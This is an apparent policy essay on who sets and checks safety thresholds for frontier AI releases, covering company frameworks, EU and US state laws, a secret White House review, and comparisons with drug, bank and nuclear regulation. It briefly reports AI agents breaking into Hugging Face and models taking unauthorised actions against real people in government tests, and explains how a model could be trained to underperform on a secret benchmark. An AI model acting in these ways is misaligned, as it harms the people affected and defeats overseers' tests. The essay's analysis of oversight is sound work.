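On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold on accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the report published with its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

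A good reason to let expectations count is that test scores show progress has sped up only after the research behind them is over. In its original October filing, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before. If the company waited for observations, it could miss the next acceleration too. A false alarm would mean some unnecessary precautions, while a missed acceleration could leave the company building models faster than it can check them.

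A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, however. METR could at least examine the data behind the August estimate. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing the forecasts for future models, and the filing omits which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects and when. Anthropic says the redactions cover information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still can't see the evidence behind the conclusion. The same wording would let a less cautious company stay below the threshold by predicting less acceleration.

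A company's admission of danger is normally more believable than its claim of safety, because the admission goes against the company's interests. That makes Anthropic more credible here, but less than it might seem, since investors may see faster research as good news.

Meeting the threshold doesn't stop Anthropic from building or releasing models. The company plans to keep records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to check systematically how its models behave and to do ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers.

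Anthropic must get outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see nearly all of the report, and the company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with Anthropic, but its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision.

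In the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are weaker than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is when a company would be most tempted to skimp on precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it.

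OpenAI's experience in August 2026 shows that following a framework can delay training and raise computing costs. Based on its own tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's latest models. The largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

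OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, the company's first to do so. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The framework wasn't the only reason for the slowdown. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company said that both events had made stronger safeguards more urgent. OpenAI also had to design much of its response as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that the framework didn't yet specify what a Critical rating would require. Astra shows that a company may act on its own threshold even when doing so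 slows it down. We can't tell from this case how often companies do so, because the public rarely hears about a model that its developer quietly judged to be just below the threshold.

### What the law adds

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

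Companies that sign this chapter must cover four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. For each one, the company defines its own measurable risk tiers, chooses state-of-the-art tests and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone suitable. It sends its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models.

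Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and it can fine a company that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

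This is still not approval regulation, because a company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to accept its evidence. But because the office can order changes later, companies have good reason to find out beforehand what evidence it will accept. Companies and the office could therefore gradually come to negotiate evidence standards in Europe, even if the law never requires it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, figures that Anthropic later used in its draft federal bill. But the law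 leaves each company to define the capability thresholds that would signal such a risk and to choose the tests.

The law now requires a company to publish its framework and follow it. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.02% of the $5 billion that approval was worth in the earlier example. A fine that small won't deter a company determined to release a dangerous model, but the publicity might.

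Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in *Trust but Verify*. They argue that governments may get stuck with bad rules if they regulate too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. This only works if the government is able to check them, and Singer and colleagues say California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also see the law as a first step that will produce evidence for later policies.

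New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law much closer to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

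| Regime | Who writes the threshold | Who picks the tests | Who can object | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks alone | The developer | The developer | Staff, directors and invited reviewers | The developer |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer, for four dangers that the code names | The developer, often with outside evaluators | The AI Office and a scientific panel | The developer; the Commission can demand restriction or withdrawal |
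| SB 53 | The law defines a catastrophe; the developer sets capability thresholds | The developer | The attorney general, if the company breaks the law or its own framework | The developer |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much as in California | The developer | The attorney general and the new state office | The developer |

All three laws make a developer's bar more visible and harder to ignore, but none raises it. A company with a demanding framework can be penalized for missing its own target, while a competitor that promised less can do the same thing without breaking a rule, so companies have a reason to promise less. The European code partly offsets this incentive by naming dangers that everyone must cover and requiring up-to-date tests, and the AI Office can challenge a framework it considers too weak.

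### Government testers without a veto

Governments also test some frontier models themselves, but only because companies let them. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a US Commerce Department institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, has similar voluntary arrangements.

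The testers look for dangerous capabilities and try to get past a model's safeguards, then tell the company what they found. In 2025, for example, the American centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company and the government did not have to agree on a pass mark, because both wanted the flaws fixed. Agreement would be harder if the testers thought a finished model was too dangerous to release.

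A government that relies on voluntary access can also lose it. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release. By 11 October, the administration had reversed this decision. Nothing in the report suggests that the developers themselves wanted to shut the British testers out. Britain can't rely on these tests as a condition of release without a legal right to the models, and even then a company could refuse to offer a model in Britain.

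### Who should write the bar?

On 16 September 2026, twenty advocacy groups wrote to the leaders of the US Senate demanding that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. They argued that companies had released products that endangered their users and had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They also wanted compulsory independent audits. They objected mainly to letting a company with billions of dollars at stake decide what counts as safe enough. Critics of individual frameworks have made the same point. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version, finds the new lower warning levels a welcome change but the framework still dependent on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

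The companies' best argument is that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. Anthropic says it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. A government agency that knows less about the models would probably find this even harder. Google DeepMind says some precautions do little good unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a reason not to rely on any one company's voluntary promises, so it supports common rules as much as it supports flexibility.

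Anthropic accepts part of the critics' case. Its policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic would also like countries to agree on standards of evidence, so that they don't compete by lowering them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

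In the Senate, majority leader John Thune, fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating a bill. Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that a company was taking reasonable steps.

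In Kaplow's terms, a duty of care is a standard, so the commerce secretary and the courts would have to decide case by case what "reasonable steps" means. A company might therefore not learn that its evidence was inadequate until its model was ready for release. The negotiators also disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz spoke of a role for "independent judges".

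Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed something closer to a prescribed standard. Under the principles described in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for frontier models and update them as risks changed. The government and outside organisations would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside groups tested whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. The principles set out no consequences for a model that failed, and the aide left enforcement for later discussions.

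A separate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson, by contrast, warned against smothering American innovation with burdensome rules. Delaying a useful and safe model does deprive people of its benefits. But this is a stronger argument against a slow or badly designed test than against having the government write one at all.

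The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. One federal rule would be simpler for developers than a different one in each state. The advocacy groups wanted Congress to set a minimum and let states go further. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act before a federal agency had written its own standards, American developers could temporarily have fewer duties than they have now.

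The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the two parties had not agreed on a bill and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. Democrats then won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, which puts Cantwell in line to chair the committee again. A bill would still need President Trump's signature. In September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, though a month later his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

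## Who knows the bar, and is it the same for every developer?

While Congress argued over a law, the White House had already set up its own review of frontier models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for something close to a prescribed test for one danger, hacking, but keeps that test secret. Officials then wrote a separate framework for reviewing models before release, which the government has also refused to publish. The public therefore can't tell what evidence officials ask for or whether it is the same for every company.

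### A benchmark that few people may read

The White House's public order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, but must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Developers and researchers learn the results only "as appropriate".

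The order also provides for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify, and can give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with them to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early to strengthen their defences. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not the public release as news reports usually say, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month.

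One clause bars reading this part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but another preserves agencies' powers under existing laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic's newest models. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model can't sue under the order.

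A benchmark can be the same for every developer and still be opaque. Suppose the NSA gives every model the same 200 secret hacking tasks and designates any model that completes at least 120. That standard would be prescribed, but a rival developer couldn't check that the agency had used the same tasks each time, and an outside expert couldn't point out that 30 of them were faulty. The public couldn't distinguish this system from one in which the director decided each case by instinct.

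Secrecy is easier to justify for this benchmark than for most tests, because a high score brings government scrutiny and perhaps a delay, so a company may want a low one. If the company knew the threshold was 120 tasks and its model completed 123, it could train the model to fail four of them. If it didn't know the threshold, it would have to hide much more of the model's ability, and testers would be more likely to notice. This is a reason to hide the tasks and perhaps the exact threshold, but a much weaker reason to hide which kinds of ability the benchmark covers, how many attempts a model gets, or how a company can challenge the result.

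### The voluntary framework

The three leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, helped to shape the framework. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *White House moves toward voluntary AI model review framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director sent them a draft and they jointly submitted edits. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

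Officials went through the framework with invited companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google also attended and that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

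Almost everything the public knows about the contents comes from people who spoke anonymously after the briefing. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A model that is state of the art in June may not be in December, even though it is just as good at hacking. National security risks could include help with biological weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark wouldn't measure. It isn't clear how officials combine these loose terms with the classified threshold.

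Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt, as also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework reportedly specifies that nothing in it restricts these models after release. If a closed model and an open one are equally good at hacking, only the closed one falls under the review, even though it is the only one that could still be withdrawn after release.

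On safety grounds alone, exempting open models is backwards, but there are practical reasons for it. Many of the open models that worry US officials are Chinese, and their developers would be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. Smaller American companies aren't sure whether the exemption helps them. They face fewer obstacles, but Nolan reports a worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

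During the 30 days, the model would sit in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have only limited access. Officials asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. They would therefore test roughly what customers will get, but they would also request changes when delay is most expensive for the company. Several officials would take part in the review instead of one office, which could catch more problems, though different officials might ask for different things.

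### The dispute over publication

On the day the White House announced that the framework was finished, five Democratic senators asked it to explain how it decides when to restrict a model. In their letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. They asked which officials decide, under what legal authority, and how a company can contest the decision. They also asked how the administration distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk.

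The senators supported restricting models that are really dangerous, but objected to doing it unpredictably. They argued that customers who can't rely on access to American models may switch to Chinese ones. They wanted Congress to put a public process into law.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, though they accepted that it might need to withhold some parts. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture. Outsiders can't tell whether the three companies' joint edits weakened the framework,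 because neither the draft nor the final version is public.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four parts of the government on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Two weeks later the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed almost nothing beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

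The group then narrowed its request to the framework, the documents identifying trusted partners, the legal authority for the programme, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

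| What the government withheld | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privilege for internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | The same privilege |
| 28 messages to AI labs identifying trusted partners, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, the information-sharing law and commercial confidentiality |

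The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration refused despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The government cited only one record on its legal authority, the draft order.

The dates in the index show that five weeks before officials finished the framework, they were already telling labs which partners could have early access. At least some of the case-by-case decisions therefore came before the common rules.

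The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, but the official's remark in August suggested that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the remark may have been careless. A judge could read the seven pages in private and order the government to release some of them, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November, and the text was still secret.

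### How much has to stay secret?

The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. The most obvious security reasons concern the benchmark and the trusted partners. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the benchmark's hacking tasks which attacks American officials fear most, and might also learn of unfixed flaws. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify which companies hold a powerful unreleased model. The government also says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists, which companies have a legitimate interest in protecting.

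Storage arrangements may be sensitive too. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding a lot of detailed information about AI models could become a target for attackers. A framework that explained exactly where officials keep the models and who can log in would make an attack easier.

These reasons seem too narrow to justify withholding all seven pages. A hacker gains nothing from knowing how long a company has to contest a decision. Newspapers reported the definition of a covered model within two days of the briefing, with no obvious damage. If the framework contains more sensitive details than the reports suggest, the government could put those in a classified annex, as the senators proposed for its reply to them.

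Secrecy can also make a voluntary review less effective. Semafor reports industry concern that companies that weren't briefed won't take part because they know too little about the review. If one of them builds a dangerous model, officials may find out later than they would have under a published framework.

Some critics dispute that the review is voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. Two weeks after the Commerce Department imposed them, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI said it didn't believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI opened the model to the public only after the government approved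 a broad launch.

Like the liberal Center for American Progress, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". The claim would be tested if a company declined a request and released its model anyway, but none of the reported cases involves such a refusal. If the critics are right, the United States already has a form of approval regulation for some frontier models, with an evidence standard that the public can't read.

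### What medical regulators publish, and when

Medical regulators also keep a lot secret while a product is in development. A Pre-Submission is normally confidential because a question about a trial can show competitors what a company is making, which patients it hopes to treat and how far along it is. If companies expected the agency to publish their questions, they might ask vaguer ones, and the agency would learn about problems later. But confidentiality means the next company may waste money on a trial design that the regulator has already told a competitor it won't accept.

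The case for confidentiality is weaker once a medicine is on sale. In 2017 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into the European Medicines Agency's contacts with companies before they apply for approval. She was concerned that these contacts could influence the later decision, or appear to. She urged the agency to separate advisers from assessors, and in 2019 asked it to publish a log of the contacts for each approved medicine, with the experts' names. She also asked for more detail about the company's questions and the advice it received.

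O'Reilly got part of this. The agency's public assessment reports now usually list the dates of the scientific advice, the experts who coordinated it and the topics it covered. A reader might learn that a company asked about the main endpoint of its trial, but often not what the agency replied, which the reader would need to know to tell whether two companies got the same advice. Advice on medicines that companies abandon before applying also stays private, so other companies can't learn from it.

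The US FDA has begun to publish its complete response letters, which tell companies why it won't approve a drug in its current form. For many years it mostly left companies to describe these letters themselves. Lurie and colleagues (2015), most of them FDA staff, compared 61 letters with the companies' announcements. The press releases mentioned only 14% of the points in the letters. The FDA had asked for a new clinical trial in 32 cases, and in 13 of these the company didn't tell the public. Eleven companies put out no press release.

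The FDA published about 200 of the letters in July 2025, covering drugs it had since approved. Many were already available in its files on those drugs. In September it added 89 letters, including some about products it had still not approved, and promised to release new letters soon after sending them. It removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing a letter.

Competitors and investors can now read many of the FDA's objections in its letters to drug companies. A company planning a similar drug can check whether the agency accepted a small trial or demanded another one. But the letters come at the end of a process that may have lasted years, and they don't have to include the advice the company received before its trial. Readers may not be able to tell whether the company ignored the FDA's advice or the FDA changed its mind.

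### Did similar products face different demands?

The amount of evidence behind FDA approvals varies widely. Downing and colleagues (2014) studied the new drugs approved between 2005 and 2012 and found that 37% of the approved uses rested on a single main trial, although the FDA has traditionally expected two. This doesn't in itself show unfair treatment, because it makes sense to ask for less evidence about a drug for a rare and fatal disease than about another blood pressure pill. Comparing products for similar patients is a fairer way to test whether the FDA holds developers to the same standard.

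Two treatments for advanced melanoma, a skin cancer, come closer to that. In February 2024 the FDA gave accelerated approval to lifileucel, based mainly on a trial with no comparison group. Tumours shrank substantially in 31.5% of 73 patients. In July 2025 it rejected Replimune's RP1, although about a third of 140 patients had responded in a trial that also had no comparison group. Replimune reported that the FDA didn't consider the trial adequate and well controlled.

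One difference is that patients took RP1 with nivolumab, an established cancer drug, so the trial couldn't easily show how much RP1 had contributed. Lifileucel patients also received other drugs as part of their treatment, so experts can disagree about whether the two decisions were consistent. But they can base their arguments on the trial designs, the response rates and at least some of the FDA's reasons.

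Outsiders know much less about the bar for AI models. The table combines the senators' account with Forlini's report on how the government treated models from three companies in the summer of 2026.

| Models | What the government did | What happened to access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June, after release | Anthropic shut both off within hours. Some partners regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the controls ended on 30 June |
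| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | A small group of partners got access on 26 June and the public on 9 July |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No reported restriction |

Anthropic fared worst. The directive barred foreign nationals from using its models, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it had to cut off everyone. The government gave no public details of its security concern, but the senators say it was later described as a narrow jailbreak finding. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's work for the Defense Department, so some people suspected retaliation.

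The different outcomes could also have innocent explanations. Anthropic had already released its models, so officials who were worried about them had no time for a quiet review. OpenAI had not yet released its model and had just seen what could happen to a company in a dispute with the government. Google's model may have been less dangerous. The outcomes alone don't show whether officials applied different standards to similar models or the same standard to different ones.

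Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute provide a little evidence that the models differed. Nolan reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by a version of GPT-5.6. But the institute traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so the counts exaggerate the difference. It had also switched off important safeguards, and it ran the tests after the American government had restricted both models. Mythos 5 took more unauthorised actions in those tests, but that doesn't show it was easier to jailbreak or more useful to a hacker.

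To check whether officials hold every developer to the same threshold, a rival or an outside expert would need to know the threshold, exactly which version of each model officials tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had at each task, and how it scored. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds at a hacking task 20% of the time on a single attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. If officials gave one company's model ten attempts and another's only one, two equally dangerous models could end up on opposite sides of the threshold.

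They would also need a record of what officials demanded from each company and why, because scores don't show why one company got a polite request and another an immediate ban. Even with complete records, three cases are too few to separate favouritism from coincidence, unless someone in government wrote down an improper reason. The FDA's hundreds of letters offer a much better chance of finding a pattern.

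Developers would have good reason to object to full publication, since the records could reveal weaknesses in their models. Congressional staff or other investigators with security clearance could compare the cases in private and publish only their conclusions, but the public would then have to trust the investigators.

### When the reviewer sees more than the reader

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much readers may have to take on trust. METR had access to the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which it published on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found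 most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

Even if that is a good reason, the company under review decided what the public could see. It could give the same reason for redacting something that was merely embarrassing, and readers couldn't tell the difference from the redacted page.

The assessment is still worth much more than the company's word alone. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so having access to the company evidently didn't stop METR from criticising it. METR also told readers that most of its best evidence was missing, so they know not to treat the published part as the whole case.

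Readers can't check METR's judgement. Another expert might choose a different baseline or think that AI had contributed less to the speed-up. An expert with only the redacted version can question METR's method in general but can't redo the calculation.

The assessment also covers only one company. To compare Anthropic with OpenAI or Google DeepMind, METR would need similar data from all three, covering the same period and the same kinds of task. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic is speeding up more than its competitors or only appears to be because it let someone measure it. A developer that refuses outside review may even look safer than one that allows it.

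## Can a fixed minimum be combined with case-by-case agreement?

Bank supervisors, who can compare many banks, found that they often disagreed about the same risk. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, published an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed identical hypothetical loans. Arnal and Lannoo (2026) report in *Do Not Blame Basel* that the differences would have moved a 10% capital ratio by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, and by two percentage points at the extremes.

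In 2017 the Committee abolished some internal models and set an output floor for the rest. Banks can still use the models their supervisors have approved, but the floor limits how much those models can reduce their capital requirements.

### A floor under banks' own models

A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, the total of its loans and other exposures, each adjusted for risk. Under the output floor, a bank must use either the total from its approved models or 72.5% of the total from the standard formula, whichever is higher.

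Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the formula and €50 billion under its model. The floor raises the lower figure to €72.5 billion. At a requirement of 8%, the bank needs €5.8 billion of capital, compared with €4 billion under the model alone and €8 billion under the formula.

This bank gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further. That limit is useful because German banks with approved models reported default risks more than a fifth lower than other banks did for the same borrowers. But a bank whose model gives €90 billion can still save €1.4 billion of capital by lowering its estimates to the floor.

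If the €50 billion figure is right, the floor makes the bank hold 45% more capital than its risks require. The floor also gives the bank less reason to keep lending to safe borrowers, because it could switch to riskier loans that raise the model's figure to €70 billion and, if the formula treats both kinds of loan alike, still need €5.8 billion of capital.

Because the floor applies to the bank's total, a cautious estimate for some loans can offset an optimistic one for others. For example, two portfolios might each count as €50 billion under the formula. If the bank's models give €25 billion for the first and €48 billion for the second, the total is €73 billion and the floor has no effect, even though the models' figure for the first portfolio is half the formula's.

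Supervisors disagree about whether closer inspection could replace the floor. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed the internal models of banks it supervises. It made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models it reviewed. Arnal and Lannoo argue that large differences between banks remained, so a common limit is still necessary. But Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reports that a senior French official thinks this review and later repairs have already dealt with the problem. Giving the banks another set of identical loans to assess would help settle the question.

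### A common minimum, adopted at different speeds

The floor was supposed to begin everywhere in January 2023. The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in force in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. The Committee has no legal power over the others. Britain will start in January 2027, two years later than planned, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026).

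The European Union started in 2025 and is raising the percentage in steps. The table shows the effect on the bank with €100 billion under the formula and €50 billion under its model.

| Year | Floor | Risk-weighted assets | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | €50bn | €4.0bn |
| 2026 | 55% | €55bn | €4.4bn |
| 2027 | 60% | €60bn | €4.8bn |
| 2028 | 65% | €65bn | €5.2bn |
| 2029 | 70% | €70bn | €5.6bn |
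| From 2030 | 72.5% | €72.5bn | €5.8bn |

The EU also allows temporary exceptions that can weaken the floor considerably. Until the end of 2032, a loan to a company without a credit rating can count at 65% of its value in the floor calculation if the bank puts the company's chance of default at 0.5% or less. The €10 million loan in the earlier example qualifies, because the bank put that chance at 0.38%. The exception lowers the fully phased-in floor for this loan from €7.25 million to €4.7 million, which is less than the roughly €6.1 million the bank's model produced. The floor would therefore have no effect on a bank that made only such loans. Because the bank's own estimate decides whether a loan qualifies, the exception brings back some of the incentive that the floor was meant to remove.

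Banks want the EU to make these exceptions permanent. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) promises "clear proposals" on both the floor and the exceptions. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the full rules add little to the capital the sector needs as a whole, and that no evidence shows capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. Wilkes's *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (2026) reports that Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting the French push for capital relief. A common percentage hasn't ended the bargaining, but it has made much of it public, so other supervisors can object.

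The United States may do without a general floor. In March 2026 its regulators proposed dropping internal models for most purposes, which would leave few modelled figures for a floor to apply to. The largest banks could still use models for trading risk. In some cases the standard formula would then set a ceiling, so a bank whose model gave 120 could use the formula's 100 instead. On 1 December the Federal Reserve was still preparing the final rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

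### Arguing that a plant is safe

British nuclear regulation starts from a goal instead of a formula. The law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". A nuclear site licence adds 36 conditions, most of which also set goals and leave the details to the operator, as ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains. (ONR is the Office for Nuclear Regulation.)

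An operator has to take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a second cooling system would cut the yearly chance of a £5 billion accident from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. Over 30 years, it would prevent an average of £13.5 million in losses. The operator would have to install the system if it cost £10 million, and probably even £20 million, but not £500 million.

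The operator sets out its reasoning in a safety case. For example, it might claim that two independent pumps will keep the reactor cool, and support this with calculations and test records. Inspectors from the regulator, ONR, look for gaps, such as a flood that could stop both pumps at once, and ONR can withhold permission for the next stage of work until the operator has an answer. ONR also sets some fixed numerical targets for accidents, including a yearly risk of death of no more than one in 10,000 for anyone living nearby, with an aim of one in a million.

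This approach suits unusual designs, because an operator can argue for a new kind of reactor before detailed rules for it exist. Google DeepMind already requires safety cases for its most capable models, but an internal body decides whether those safety cases are good enough.

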